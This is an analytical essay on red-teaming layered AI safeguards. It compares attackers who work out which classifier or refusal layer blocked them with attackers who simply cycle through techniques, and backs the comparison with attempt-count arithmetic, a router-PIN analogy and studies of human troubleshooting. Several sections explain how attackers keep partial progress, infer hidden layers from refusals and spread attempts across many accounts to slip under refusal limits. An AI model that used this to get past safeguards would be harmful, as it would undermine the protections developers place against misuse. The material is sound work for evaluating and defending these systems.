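# Diagnosis and Brute Force in Red-Teaming Layered AI Defenses

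## Layered AI defenses and two ways of testing them

A layered defense is a set of separate safeguards, or layers, around an AI model. A harmful request has to get past all of them to produce a harmful answer. Security engineers call this idea defense in depth. One layer is training the model to decline certain requests. Others are classifiers, separate models that flag requests or answers that appear harmful. Developers combine layers because no single one is reliable, and by 2026 this was normal practice. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of tools that detect malicious instructions, describes the major laboratories as converging on safeguards spread across the model, the application around it and the monitoring of its use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and later detection of abusers.

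People test layered AI defenses in roughly two ways. Some try to find out which layer stopped them and why, then use that to choose their next attempt. Others go through the techniques they know until one works. It is surprisingly hard to establish that the first way is better, even though it sounds obvious.

### One request through the stack

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for laboratory help that its developer has decided not to give the general public. The input classifier checks the request first, often along with other text. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic checks everything its Claude models read, including files, memory and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block.

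If this classifier fires, Claude never starts its answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, software that calls Claude directly then receives an empty response, usually with a field naming a policy area such as biology or cybersecurity. Claude app users usually see a notice that a less capable model has taken over. If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses instead.

If the input classifier lets the request through, the model itself may still decline. It receives the conversation and any standing instructions from the developer, and replies in ordinary prose, perhaps with an apology or a safer answer to a slightly different question. This layer is the hardest to recognize from outside. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gandalf the Red* that filters around a model generally replace the answer with a refusal message, while a defense inside the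 model changes the answer itself, which can make it hard to tell whether any defense acted. They needed their own classifier to count the refusals.

The output classifier comes next and reads what the model has written. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-step version, released with the model in September 2026. A fast classifier decides whether the conversation touches biology or cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to a slower reasoning model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, another classifier reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it writes. When these resemble the activations that precede harmful content, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to resume, so the user may see an answer stop partway. OpenAI also shows some users a message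 about additional safety checks, followed by "This content can't be shown" if the answer fails the check.

The last layer is a form of traffic-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts instead of judging each request alone. This layer tracks the account over time. The user may notice nothing at first, but can later face stricter blocking, loss of access to some capabilities, or a ban. After a run of risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily apply extra checks to every request from the account, whatever its subject. Astra also has a more cautious refusal setting, which OpenAI turns on for accounts it considers higher risk. Testers have a harder time learning from refusals because the stack can change during the test, so a request that fails on the fortieth try might have passed on the first with the same wording.

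In real systems, one component can check both inputs and outputs, as OpenAI's monitor does with prompts and answers. The order of the checks still matters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline with early rejection, in which a request that fails one check never reaches the next. If an input check refuses a request, testers therefore can't learn from that refusal what the output classifier would have done.

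Getting past one layer doesn't mean getting past the others. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that their failures will be less correlated. An attacker then faces the problem of composition, which is to combine ways past single layers into one request that passes them all.

### What testers measure

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It can be done by hand or by a program, which typically uses another language model to write the attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 manual efforts and 190 automated ones.

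A jailbreak is a request written to get around a model's refusals. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that make a system answer many different harmful requests without being redesigned for each. In its safety report on the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI argued that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so the effort required rises steeply for an attacker who needs a new trick at every turn.

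The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends on which layers of defense are running, so any report of it needs to specify them. For example, OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 and measured the share of tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark that an attacker could complete with it. The share was 83.0% with blocking switched off, almost exactly what the model scored with no jailbreak. It was 10.0% in OpenAI's first internal campaign and 0% after the company added further protections.

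They also have to define what counts as one try, because a defense can block almost every attempt and still let in many attackers who keep trying. Pfister and colleagues count whole sessions, so if an attacker fails fifty times and then gets through, the session counts as a successful attack. For one of its Astra tests, OpenAI gives the attacker *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

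Developers can't simply make every layer stricter because this increases over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests. When any layer can block a request, each one adds false alarms. OpenAI reports results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, which tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Anthropic instead loosened its safeguards in August 2026, cutting the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

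### A password and a refusal

In red-teaming, diagnosis means using the results of earlier attempts to infer which layer refused and why, and choosing the next attempt accordingly. Localization is the part of diagnosis that identifies which layer refused. A tester can localize a refusal without learning its cause, for example by establishing that the output classifier fired but not what in the answer triggered it. Brute force means making many attempts without choosing them based on why earlier ones failed. Its human form is technique-cycling, in which a person works through a list of known techniques.

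Suppose a player is trying to get a password from a chatbot that has instructions to keep it secret. A word filter blocks any message or answer containing certain words. A second model checks each answer alongside the player's message and blocks exchanges that look like attempts to extract the password. (Pfister and colleagues used defenses like these in Gandalf, an online game.) The player asks for the password indirectly and receives a polite refusal.

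Quite a few explanations fit:

- The word filter found a forbidden word in the player's message.
- The chatbot gave the password away, and the filter caught it in the answer.
- The chatbot followed its instructions and declined.
- The second model judged the exchange suspicious, even though the answer contained nothing secret.
- The chatbot misread the roundabout request and turned down something the player hadn't asked for.
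- It was chance. Chatbots' answers vary, and the same message might work next time.

More than one layer may also have been ready to block, with only the first getting the opportunity.

A player using brute force works through a list of tricks. If the seventh works, the player has the password but little idea why it worked. A player using diagnosis tries to find out which explanation for a refusal is true, and may use a turn on a message that could not possibly win, such as an innocent question about passwords in general that contains the suspect word. If the chatbot answers normally, that word alone probably isn't what triggers the filter. If it refuses, the filter is a more likely cause, though the second model might be refusing because of the subject. An attempt made purely for information is about the clearest outward sign of diagnosis, even though one probe rarely settles which explanation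 is true.

Suppose the roundabout wording gets past the filter but the second model stops it. The player has solved half the problem, but if both layers send the same refusal, the result looks exactly like a complete failure. A player who is cycling through techniques will discard the wording, while one who has worked out which layer refused can keep it and work on getting past the second model. With a single layer, there is no such partial success to lose, which is the main reason to expect diagnosis to matter more as layers are added.

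Diagnostic probes, however, use up turns and can mislead, and an account-level monitor may count them as further suspicious behavior. If extra turns carry no penalty and the seventh trick on a list happens to work, a player working through the list could finish while one using probes is still narrowing down explanations.

### Three things that look like diagnosis

Persistence is the easiest thing to mistake for diagnosis. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, a player who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even without any reasoning. Successful players may therefore have long sessions of varied attempts, and observers may later see a strategy in those attempts where there was none.

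A large repertoire gives a tester more techniques to try, which is a different advantage from being able to diagnose a failure and choose the next attempt accordingly. A tester who knows fifty techniques may get through quickly because an early choice happened to work, while one who knows three may identify exactly which layer is blocking them and have nothing to use against it. Professionals have both advantages, along with experience of the particular system. OpenAI notes that the outside firms it hires repeatedly become familiar with its policies and safeguards and refine their methods over time. When such a team succeeds, the reason could be its range of techniques, its knowledge of that particular stack, or its skill at interpreting refusals.

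Feffer and colleagues found that some red-teaming setups feed a numeric score back into the attack loop. A program can then adapt by keeping whichever wording scores higher, and it may improve steadily without any representation of which layer it is getting past. By definition this is brute force, since the choice never depends on why an attempt failed. But the program does learn from results, and grouping it with a fixed list of tricks would hide what may be the most serious rival to diagnosis. If every failed attempt gets the same refusal and a score of zero, the program can't tell which wording came closer. If each layer returns its own score, the program can also tell which layer blocked the attempt.

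Some cases are hard to classify. A language model can write out a reason for each failure before its next attempt, which reads like diagnosis even if the model would have made the same attempt anyway. It counts as diagnosis only if the reason responds to the evidence and changes what the model tries next.

OpenAI clearly believes that knowing why attacks fail is useful. In much of its internal red-teaming of Astra, testers used access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which OpenAI says gives them insight into why attacks succeed or fail. Four outside firms received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack, and the company says this let them probe weak points "far more systematically". That is an informed judgment about its own exercises, but it is not a comparison of similar testers with and without the feedback. The four firms also found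 no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity, so seeing which layer refused was evidently not enough by itself to find one.

Attackers who localize layers, meaning they work out which layer blocked them, may get through because of that skill or because they also tend to be patient, experienced and equipped with many techniques. If localization is the cause, a test that only runs through known techniques will make the defenses look safer than they are, and hiding which layer refused may be worth some inconvenience to honest users. If success comes mostly from the number of attempts, limits on repeated attempts matter more. Whether evaluations should assume attackers who localize is a separate question. The answer might be yes even while the cause is unsettled, because a developer has to plan for the most capable attacker it can reasonably expect, who may be very different from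 the average one.

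## What theory says about the cost of each search

Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect localization to matter, even if the attacker isn't clever. Suppose a stack has three layers, and a fresh attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the input classifier, a 1 in 50 chance of getting past the model's own refusal training, and a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the output classifier. Suppose also that these chances are independent. These figures are invented, and real ones would vary with the request and the attacker, but they are enough to show how the two searches differ.

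### A product and a sum

If each attempt has probability *p* of working, independently of the others, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success. An attacker using brute force needs a single attempt that beats all three layers. The chance of that is 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/100, or 1 in 50,000, so the search takes 50,000 attempts on average. For *n* layers, the average is 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) attempts.

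Now suppose the attacker can tell which layer refused and can keep whatever has worked so far. They vary the request until the input classifier lets it through, which takes 10 attempts on average. They keep that part and work on the model's refusals for another 50, then on the output classifier for another 100. The total is 160, and the general formula is 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ. (Strictly it is 158, because an attempt that gets past one layer is also the first try at the next.)

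With only one layer, the two formulas give the same answer, but the difference between them grows with each added layer. If the developer adds a fourth layer that lets through 1 attempt in 20, the average number of attempts rises from 50,000 to a million for brute force, and from 160 to 180 for going layer by layer. An attacker who makes 160 blind attempts against the original three layers has about a 0.3% chance of success.

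Both attackers here draw on the same attempts with the same odds, and neither understands the classifiers better. The difference in their results comes entirely from knowing when a layer has stopped refusing and keeping what got past it. An attacker who also works out why a layer refuses might do better still. If understanding the output classifier raised the odds against it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the sum would fall from 160 to 70.

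### The Wi-Fi PIN

Home routers had a very similar weakness. Wi-Fi Protected Setup let users join a wireless network by entering an eight-digit PIN, which allows 100 million combinations. Viehböck (2011), in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, showed that routers checked the PIN in two halves, and that the failure message arrived at a different point in the exchange depending on which half was wrong. An attacker could therefore find the first four digits in at most 10,000 tries and then start on the rest. The eighth digit was a checksum calculated from the other seven, so the second half had only 1,000 possibilities. The whole search took at most 11,000 tries. The CERT Coordination Center repeats this figure in its public warning, *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011).

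The failure messages account for only part of the drop from 100 million tries to 11,000. The checksum alone would have cut a blind search to 10 million, so the messages reduced it by a further factor of about 900. At the 1.3 seconds per try that Viehböck assumed, 10 million tries take about 150 days and 11,000 take less than four hours.

Purely mechanical diagnosis was enough for this attack. The program counted upwards until the failure message changed, then fixed the first half and counted through the second.

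The PIN is an unusually simple case, though. A correct first half stays correct whatever digits follow it, the same PIN gets the same result every time, and the attacker knows how many possibilities there are. Attackers who face an AI model can't count on any of these three properties, and the first matters most.

### When solutions don't combine

A wording that gets past the input classifier may confuse the model or lead it to write an answer that the output classifier immediately catches. The attacker then has a solution for each layer but no single request that passes all of them.

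Let *s* be the probability that a combined solution works. Suppose the attacker makes 160 attempts to find one solution per layer, uses one more to try them together, and starts over from scratch if the combination fails. Each round takes 161 attempts, and the attacker needs 1/*s* rounds on average, so the average total is about 161/*s* attempts.

| Chance *s* that the combination works | Average attempts, layer by layer | Average attempts, brute force |
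|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 322 | 50,000 |
| 0.05 | 3,220 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 16,100 | 50,000 |
| 0.003 | about 53,700 | 50,000 |

So even if composition fails 19 times out of 20, the layer-by-layer attacker needs only about a fifteenth as many attempts as brute force. The advantage disappears when *s* falls to about 0.003, but this threshold depends on the stack. With two layers that each let through 1 attempt in 10, brute force takes 100 attempts and the layer-by-layer search takes 21/*s*, so the two are equal at about *s* = 0.2. Composition therefore has to be much more reliable against a weak stack than against a strong one for the layer-by-layer search to take fewer attempts.

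Starting again from scratch also wastes attempts. An attacker could instead collect five solutions for each layer, which would take 800 attempts on average and give 125 possible combinations. At *s* = 0.05, they would need to try about 20 of these, for a total of around 820 attempts instead of 3,220. This works only if the combinations fail more or less independently. If one solution for the input classifier always ruins the model's answer, all 25 combinations that contain it will fail. In the worst case, every solution the attacker knows for one layer has the same defect, and all 125 combinations fail.

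The theoretical model also assumes, unrealistically, that an attacker can solve the layers separately and combine the solutions at the end. In a pipeline that stops at the first refusal, a request reaches the output classifier only if it gets past the input classifier and the AI model, so every change aimed at a later layer risks undoing earlier progress. Suppose each such change has a one in two chance of leaving any given earlier solution intact. The input classifier still takes 10 attempts. The AI model takes 100 instead of 50, because half the attempts never reach it. The output classifier takes 400 instead of 100, because only a quarter of attempts preserve both earlier solutions. The total is 510 attempts.

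If nothing carries over, each change has only the original 1 in 10 and 1 in 50 chances of getting past the earlier layers. The final stage then takes 100 × 10 × 50 attempts, which is 50,000 again. The product and the sum are two ends of a scale, and an attacker's place on it depends on how much progress survives each change. That amount can't be derived from theory, and composition failures measured in the records of human red-teamers are a better guide to it.

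### When attempts are limited

So far, attempts have carried no penalty. But in the layer-by-layer search, every one of the 160 attempts except the last ends in a refusal, since a request that gets past the input classifier for the first time will usually be stopped by the model's own refusal training.

Suppose a provider closes an account after five refusals. An attacker using brute force then has about a 0.01% chance of success per account, and one who works layer by layer has about 0.06%, even if the solutions to each layer combine perfectly. Both chances are so low that the limit effectively stops either attacker if they have only one account.

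An attacker with many accounts, however, can carry what they learned from one to the next. At five attempts per account, the 160 attempts of a layer-by-layer search take 32 accounts, and the 50,000 of a brute-force search take 10,000. Far more people could probably arrange 32 accounts than 10,000. If composition works only one time in 20, the layer-by-layer attacker would need 644 accounts. A limit on refusals therefore makes the two searches equally hopeless for casual attackers but may leave the full gap between them in place for organized ones, unless the provider can link the accounts.

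The router flaw shows the same interaction with delays instead of bans. Viehböck calculated that an hour's lock-out after every five wrong PINs would stretch the attack from four hours to about 92 days, and warned that a determined attacker might still succeed, since routers run for months. Under the same lock-out, a blind search through 10 million PINs would take more than 200 years. One manufacturer, Technicolor, told the CERT Coordination Center that it would lock the PIN feature after 10 wrong attempts until the owner reset it, which would defeat either search. Router owners rarely need to enter the PIN, so this causes little inconvenience. Chatbot users can get several mistaken refusals in an afternoon, so limits on refused requests involve a harder trade-off between stopping attackers and locking out legitimate users.

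But not every diagnostic probe ends in a refusal. A harmless probe that gets a normal answer can teach the tester something without counting toward the five refusals. Attackers who probe therefore do slightly better under a limit that counts only refusals than the totals above suggest.

### Layers that fail together

The figure of 50,000 also assumes that the layers fail independently. This assumption matters to developers too, because the usual argument for layering relies on the same multiplication. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a textbook version, in which several safety techniques that each fail 1% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together, and then considers whether real techniques share their failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that for generative systems "everyone recommends layers and nobody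 says what a layer is worth".

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program, on the theory that different teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this would disappoint them. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. For any particular input, two versions written separately can fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this comes to

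joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the familiar product. The second is zero if every input is equally hard, and positive otherwise. So even unrelated versions will fail together more often than the product predicts. One version's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other version failed too.

Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests, and all the misses fall in the same tenth of requests. Within that tenth, each layer misses 10%. If they fail independently there, both miss 1% of the tenth, or 0.1% of all requests. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give 0.01%, so the stack leaks ten times as much as that estimate. With three such layers, the leak is 0.01% instead of 0.0001%, a hundred times as much.

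The effect can be even larger. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a toy example in which a single version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of inputs. In the example both fail on 0.37%, so the second version removes only about a third of the failures. They also describe the best-known experiment on the subject, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far too often for independence to be plausible. Yet groups of three that decided by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

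Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, offered a more hopeful variant. If the versions come from different methods, each method has its own pattern of hard inputs, and a covariance replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance can be negative when inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than the product of their separate failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this to pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that look for attacks on a network. They concluded that pairing the two best detectors may be a mistake, because a somewhat worse detector can be more useful if it catches what the other misses. OpenAI's decision to train its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers follows the same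 logic.

At least one paper has now measured this well on AI systems. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One safeguard was a list of 174 fixed rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If they had failed independently, 1.1% of those actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did (29 of 560). The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and a judge together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independent failures would produce. By Yang's measure, two judges are worth between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, while the rules plus a judge are worth about two.

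Yang also found that improving one layer does not always improve the stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the actions that three judges together had let through. These results come from fixed collections of actions, with nobody trying to get past the safeguards. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Littlewood and Strigini similarly note that attackers control which kinds of attack an intrusion detector faces. Layers that jointly miss 1.3% of a test set could miss a far higher share of requests that an attacker has picked.

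Correlated failure narrows the gap between the two searches, mainly by reducing the number of attempts brute force needs. In the earlier example, two layers each let through 1% of attempts. If they fail independently, brute force takes 10,000 attempts and going layer by layer takes 200, a fiftyfold advantage. If both are weak only in the same tenth of requests, brute force takes 1,000. The layer-by-layer attacker needs 100 attempts to get past one layer, and the request that succeeds must lie in the weak tenth. An attacker who stays there needs about 10 more to get past the other layer, for a total of about 110 and a ninefold advantage. If the layers miss exactly the same requests, both searches take 100 attempts, and knowing which layer refused doesn't help.

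Negative correlation between layers increases the number of attempts brute force needs and also makes composition harder, because the second layer tends to catch the requests that pass the first. In the extreme case, no request passes both layers and both attackers fail. Developers who diversify their layers may therefore hinder both kinds of attack, which one would not expect from the simple formulas.

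### How much a refusal reveals

The sum also assumes that the attacker always knows which layer refused. Often they would have to find out, which takes more attempts. The standard treatment of this problem comes from circuit repair. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that finds broken components by choosing where in a circuit to measure next. For each possible measurement, the program calculates how much uncertainty about which components are broken would remain, on average, after the result. It then picks the measurement that leaves the least.

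Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possible explanations have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the amount learned from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose a tester gets a refusal and thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it came from the input classifier, a 1/4 chance that it came from the model and a 1/4 chance that it came from the output classifier. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2, which is 1.5 bits. A refusal label, meaning anything in the refusal that shows which layer produced it, supplies all 1.5 bits without further testing.

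Without a label, the tester has to run tests. A test with two outcomes yields at most 1 bit. The best first test here is whether the input classifier was responsible, because yes and no are equally likely. Half the time the answer is yes and the search ends. Otherwise the tester needs a second test to distinguish the model from the output classifier, so the average is 1.5 tests. Starting with a test for the output classifier would yield only 0.81 bits and raise the average to 1.75. The difference is small with three layers but grows in longer chains, and de Kleer and Williams show that when a row of four identical components gives a wrong output, the best place to measure is the middle.

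These tests are perfectly reliable, which is rare when testing a chatbot. A probe that points to the right answer only 80% of the time yields at most 0.28 bits of information. The tester can never be certain using such probes, however many they run, so they have to decide when to stop. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one explanation reaches a probability of about 0.9, or higher if a mistake would be serious.

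The method also relies on conditions that hold much better for circuits than for AI safeguards: every measurement takes the same effort, measuring something doesn't change it, and a component that gave one reading will give the same reading later. With a chatbot, variable answers and account-level monitoring undermine the last two. An engineer can also attach a meter to the middle of a circuit, whereas an outside tester usually sees only the final output.

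Even so, localization appears to take far fewer requests than brute force. If the attacker ran 1.5 extra tests after each of the 160 attempts, the total would rise to 400 requests, and with 10 tests it would be 1,760. Brute force would take fewer requests only if the tests added more than 300 requests per attempt, at least when solutions combine well and nobody is counting refusals. This suggests that removing labels from refusals will slow attackers down by a modest factor unless it also makes the layers very hard to tell apart by other means.

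### What an early refusal hides

When an early layer refuses a request, the later ones never return a verdict, which is called masking. With three layers, seven different sets of layers could have blocked a refused request: any one, any pair, or all three. A label identifying the input classifier as the layer that refused rules out only three of the seven. de Kleer and Williams designed their program for a related problem in circuits, where one fault can hide another and a repairer who assumes a single fault may stop too soon.

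Because of masking, a brute-force attacker rarely gets to test the output classifier, which is the hardest layer to beat. Of 50,000 blind attempts against the three-layer stack, the input classifier blocks 45,000 on average. The model refuses 4,900 of the remaining 5,000, and the output classifier blocks 99 of the 100 that reach it.

It also changes how useful a label is. Odds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would suit a tester who doesn't know how strict each layer is. In this stack, 90% of refusals of fresh attempts come from the input classifier, so a tester who knew the figures could usually guess which layer had refused, and a label would add only about half a bit. Most labels would repeat the one before. A change in the label is more valuable because it shows the attacker that something has just worked and is worth keeping. In the router attack, the program might have received thousands of identical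 failure messages before the one that mattered. Average information per refusal is therefore a poor guide to how much labels help an attacker over a whole search.

Masking can also hurt an attacker who works layer by layer. While working on the input classifier, they cannot tell whether their solution will cause trouble at later layers. They will spend about 60 attempts on average before anything reaches the output classifier, and they may then discover that the approach they have been refining makes the answer easy to catch. This is one reason *s* could be low even for a careful attacker. Occasionally testing the later layers with harmless material might give some warning, but it may not trigger the layers that matter.

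A developer can avoid much of this by running every layer on every test request and recording all the verdicts, including those from layers that would not receive the request in normal use. Developers measure correlation between layers the same way. But *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that the formula for two layers' joint failure holds exactly only when both judge the same input. Deployed layers run in sequence, and one that rewrites a prompt or adds text to it changes the next layer's input, so the recorded verdicts may not exactly match those in the deployed system.

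Developers who count only the refusals from normal operation can badly misjudge how hard each layer is to pass. In the example, the input classifier produces 90% of the refusals and the output classifier about 0.2%, although the output classifier is ten times as hard to pass. If the same three checks could run in the opposite order, the output classifier would refuse 49,500 of the 50,000 attempts, the model 490 and the input classifier 9, and one attempt would still get through.

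## Studies of expert and novice troubleshooters

Those calculations assume attackers who never forget what they have tried and never cling to a wrong theory, but people do both. Most of what researchers know about how people track down a failure comes from studies of technicians, programmers and mechanics doing repair work, which date back to at least the 1960s. These studies help to answer whether skilled people search the way the theory recommends, and whether searching that way is what makes them skilled.

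### Four ways to find a fault

When a car's engine turns over but doesn't start, a mechanic can trace the fuel from the tank through the pump to the engine, checking at each point whether it is still flowing, or start at the engine and work backwards. A mechanic who has seen the same problem before can go straight to a remembered cause, such as a blown fuse. The mechanic can also check for fuel halfway along the system, which rules out about half the possible causes whatever the result. Or the mechanic can hypothesize that the pump isn't getting any power, work out what else would have to be true, and check that.

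Matching is the only one of these methods that doesn't require knowing how the parts connect. This makes it fast, but risky when a familiar symptom has an unfamiliar cause.

The method experts use depends mostly on how well they know the system, according to earlier research summarized in *Uncovering Expertise-Related Differences in Troubleshooting Performance* (Van Gog, Paas and van Merrienboer, 2005). On familiar equipment, experts compare the symptoms with failures they remember. On unfamiliar equipment, they have to reason from how the system works, as a novice would, but they form a picture of the system faster and have better strategies for searching it.

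Most people seem to use tracing by default. *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis* reports three studies, with 76, 98 and 105 participants. On average, 72% to 77% of participants' tests moved backwards through the system one step at a time. Their scores for elimination, using a result to rule out parts without testing them, averaged only 17 to 28 on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. The standard deviations were above 43 points, so some people evidently used elimination a great deal and others hardly at all. Tracing is slow in a long chain, but it is easy to keep track of because the person only has to remember how far they have got.

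### Many quick checks

Skilled technicians don't necessarily choose informative tests either. *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (Rasmussen, 1969) describes recordings of electronics technicians thinking aloud as they repaired oscilloscopes, television sets and laboratory instruments. Rasmussen worked at Denmark's nuclear research establishment at Risø and studied how people diagnose faults in order to design better displays for reactor operators. The technicians were known as efficient troubleshooters and knew the instruments as users, but they didn't specialize in repairing them. Rasmussen called his conclusions from the first thirty cases premature. In 1974, he and Aage Jensen, who headed the maintenance group, published a case study of electronic troubleshooting.

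The screen of a broken television or oscilloscope often shows features that, with some reasoning, point very closely to the fault. The technicians noticed these features and sometimes mentioned them aloud, but generally used them only to decide which part of the instrument to look at. Then they ignored the screen and followed a routine. They replaced the vacuum tubes, because tubes often fail, and then measured voltages and waveforms until they found one that differed from normal. They seldom reasoned about how the circuit worked. Even when the experimenters had designed a fault so that there was an obvious shortcut to finding it, the technicians found the fault by their standard methods.

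This routine is wasteful if judged by how much information each test provides. Rasmussen thought it made sense because it replaced complicated evaluations with a series of simple decisions and found the fault very efficiently in most cases. He warned designers not to base displays on their own habits of careful reasoning, since the technicians using the displays would not share those habits.

Whether he was right depends on how long a clever test takes, including the time to think of it. Suppose eight components are equally likely to have failed, and checking one takes a minute. Checking them one by one takes 4.4 minutes on average. Halving the possibilities with each test takes three tests, which saves time only if each test takes less than about a minute and a half. With 64 components, checking one by one takes about 32 minutes on average and halving takes six tests, so each test could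 take five minutes and still save time.

Remembering which parts usually fail narrows the gap further. If one of the eight components causes half of all failures and the technician starts with it, checking the components one by one takes 2.9 checks on average. The most informative sequence of tests starts with the same check and takes 2.4.

The technicians' mix of methods looks fairly sensible. They used the information on the screen when it could rule out most of the instrument, and switched to quick checks when only a few suspect parts remained. But Rasmussen didn't time their methods against a cleverer alternative, and he found that their routines were very hard to change, so some of what he saw may have been habit.

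### Being wrong without getting stuck

Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, found that experts did not make better guesses than novices about the cause of a failure.

Vessey recorded 16 programmers at a state government computer centre in Brisbane as they debugged a sales-report program written in COBOL, a business programming language. She had disabled a single instruction, so the report kept repeating numbers that should have appeared only once. Half the programmers got a version with the bug near the top of the program's logic, and half got one with the same kind of bug deeper in the logic. Each had the program, some input data, and both the correct and the incorrect printout.

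Nine of the 16 programmers stated a hypothesis, for a total of 19. Only one person, whom Vessey classed as an expert, named the right cause. The experts made fewer guesses than the novices, and their first guesses were no better. But they were less committed to their guesses, and would mention a possible cause and then go on reading the program. Four programmers, all of whom Vessey classed as novices, were so sure of an early guess that they either didn't try to understand the program or didn't check their proposed fix.

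The most common wrong guess, accounting for nine of the 19, was that the program failed to clear the print line between records. The printout already ruled this out, because the first part of the report was correct, and an uncleared line would have made it wrong too. The programmers who made this guess generally searched the code for the missing instruction. They could have rejected the guess without another test by asking what the report would look like if the instruction were missing.

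This applies quite directly to red-teaming. A tester who suspects that a word filter caused the latest refusal can look back for earlier messages that contained the same word and got through. This check requires no new requests, so it can't alert anyone.

Two of Vessey's novices used a "shotgun" approach, making one change after another and relying on the researcher to tell them whether each was right. This is very close to technique-cycling, with the researcher in place of the chatbot. They took 32 and 37 minutes, while the four experts with the same bug averaged about 17. But the other two novices with that bug, who reasoned badly, took 38 and 39 minutes, so the shotgun approach was no slower than theirs in this tiny group. One of the shotgun programmers eventually proposed the correct fix along with several earlier changes that they hadn't removed.

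Vessey's method of deciding who was an expert is a problem, though. She first asked managers, who judged mainly by years of experience. Their experts averaged 20 minutes and their novices 23, a small difference. She then regrouped the programmers by how smoothly they had worked, counting how often they switched activities, went back to re-examine the problem, or jumped to another part of the program. The new experts averaged just under 16 minutes and the new novices 28. All five programmers who had proposed wrong fixes were now classed as novices. The two groupings agreed on only 10 of the 16 people, and the fastest programmer had been in the job for two weeks.

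This second grouping is partly circular. Someone still stuck after 38 minutes has had far more time to switch and jump around than someone who finished in nine, and a wrong fix sends a programmer back to the problem. The study therefore can't show that working smoothly makes people fast. Vessey herself wanted the method tested on new data. Her negative results are more convincing. Experience predicted speed only weakly, and good first guesses didn't explain it either.

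### Knowing how the parts connect

The programmers who were willing to drop their guesses were usually also building an understanding of how the program worked. Vessey found that two features were enough to reproduce her classification for 15 of the 16 people. The experts kept several possibilities open and understood the bug in terms of the whole program. Whether someone started with the printout or the code made no difference.

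Lancaster and Kolodner (1987), in *Problem Solving in a Natural Task as a Function of Experience*, observed three students of car mechanics at a technical school. The novice was in the first quarter of the course, the intermediate student was starting the second year, and the advanced student was near the end of it and already worked part-time as a mechanic. Once a week the instructor put one fault in a car, and the experimenter played a customer with a complaint such as "cranks but will not start". The novice correctly diagnosed one of four faults, the intermediate student three of six and the advanced student three of four. Three people are far too few for these scores to mean much, but the recordings of their reasoning are more useful.

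The advanced student usually worked out which of the car's systems had failed, such as fuel or ignition, before looking for a faulty part within it. The novice jumped between whole systems and single parts. The students also differed in what they knew about connections. When the novice couldn't hear the fuel pump, he or she concluded that the pump was bad. The advanced student thought the silence needed explaining, since a pump also stops if its electricity supply fails. Lancaster and Kolodner think the novice could have said, if asked, that the pump needed power, but the novice didn't use that fact while working.

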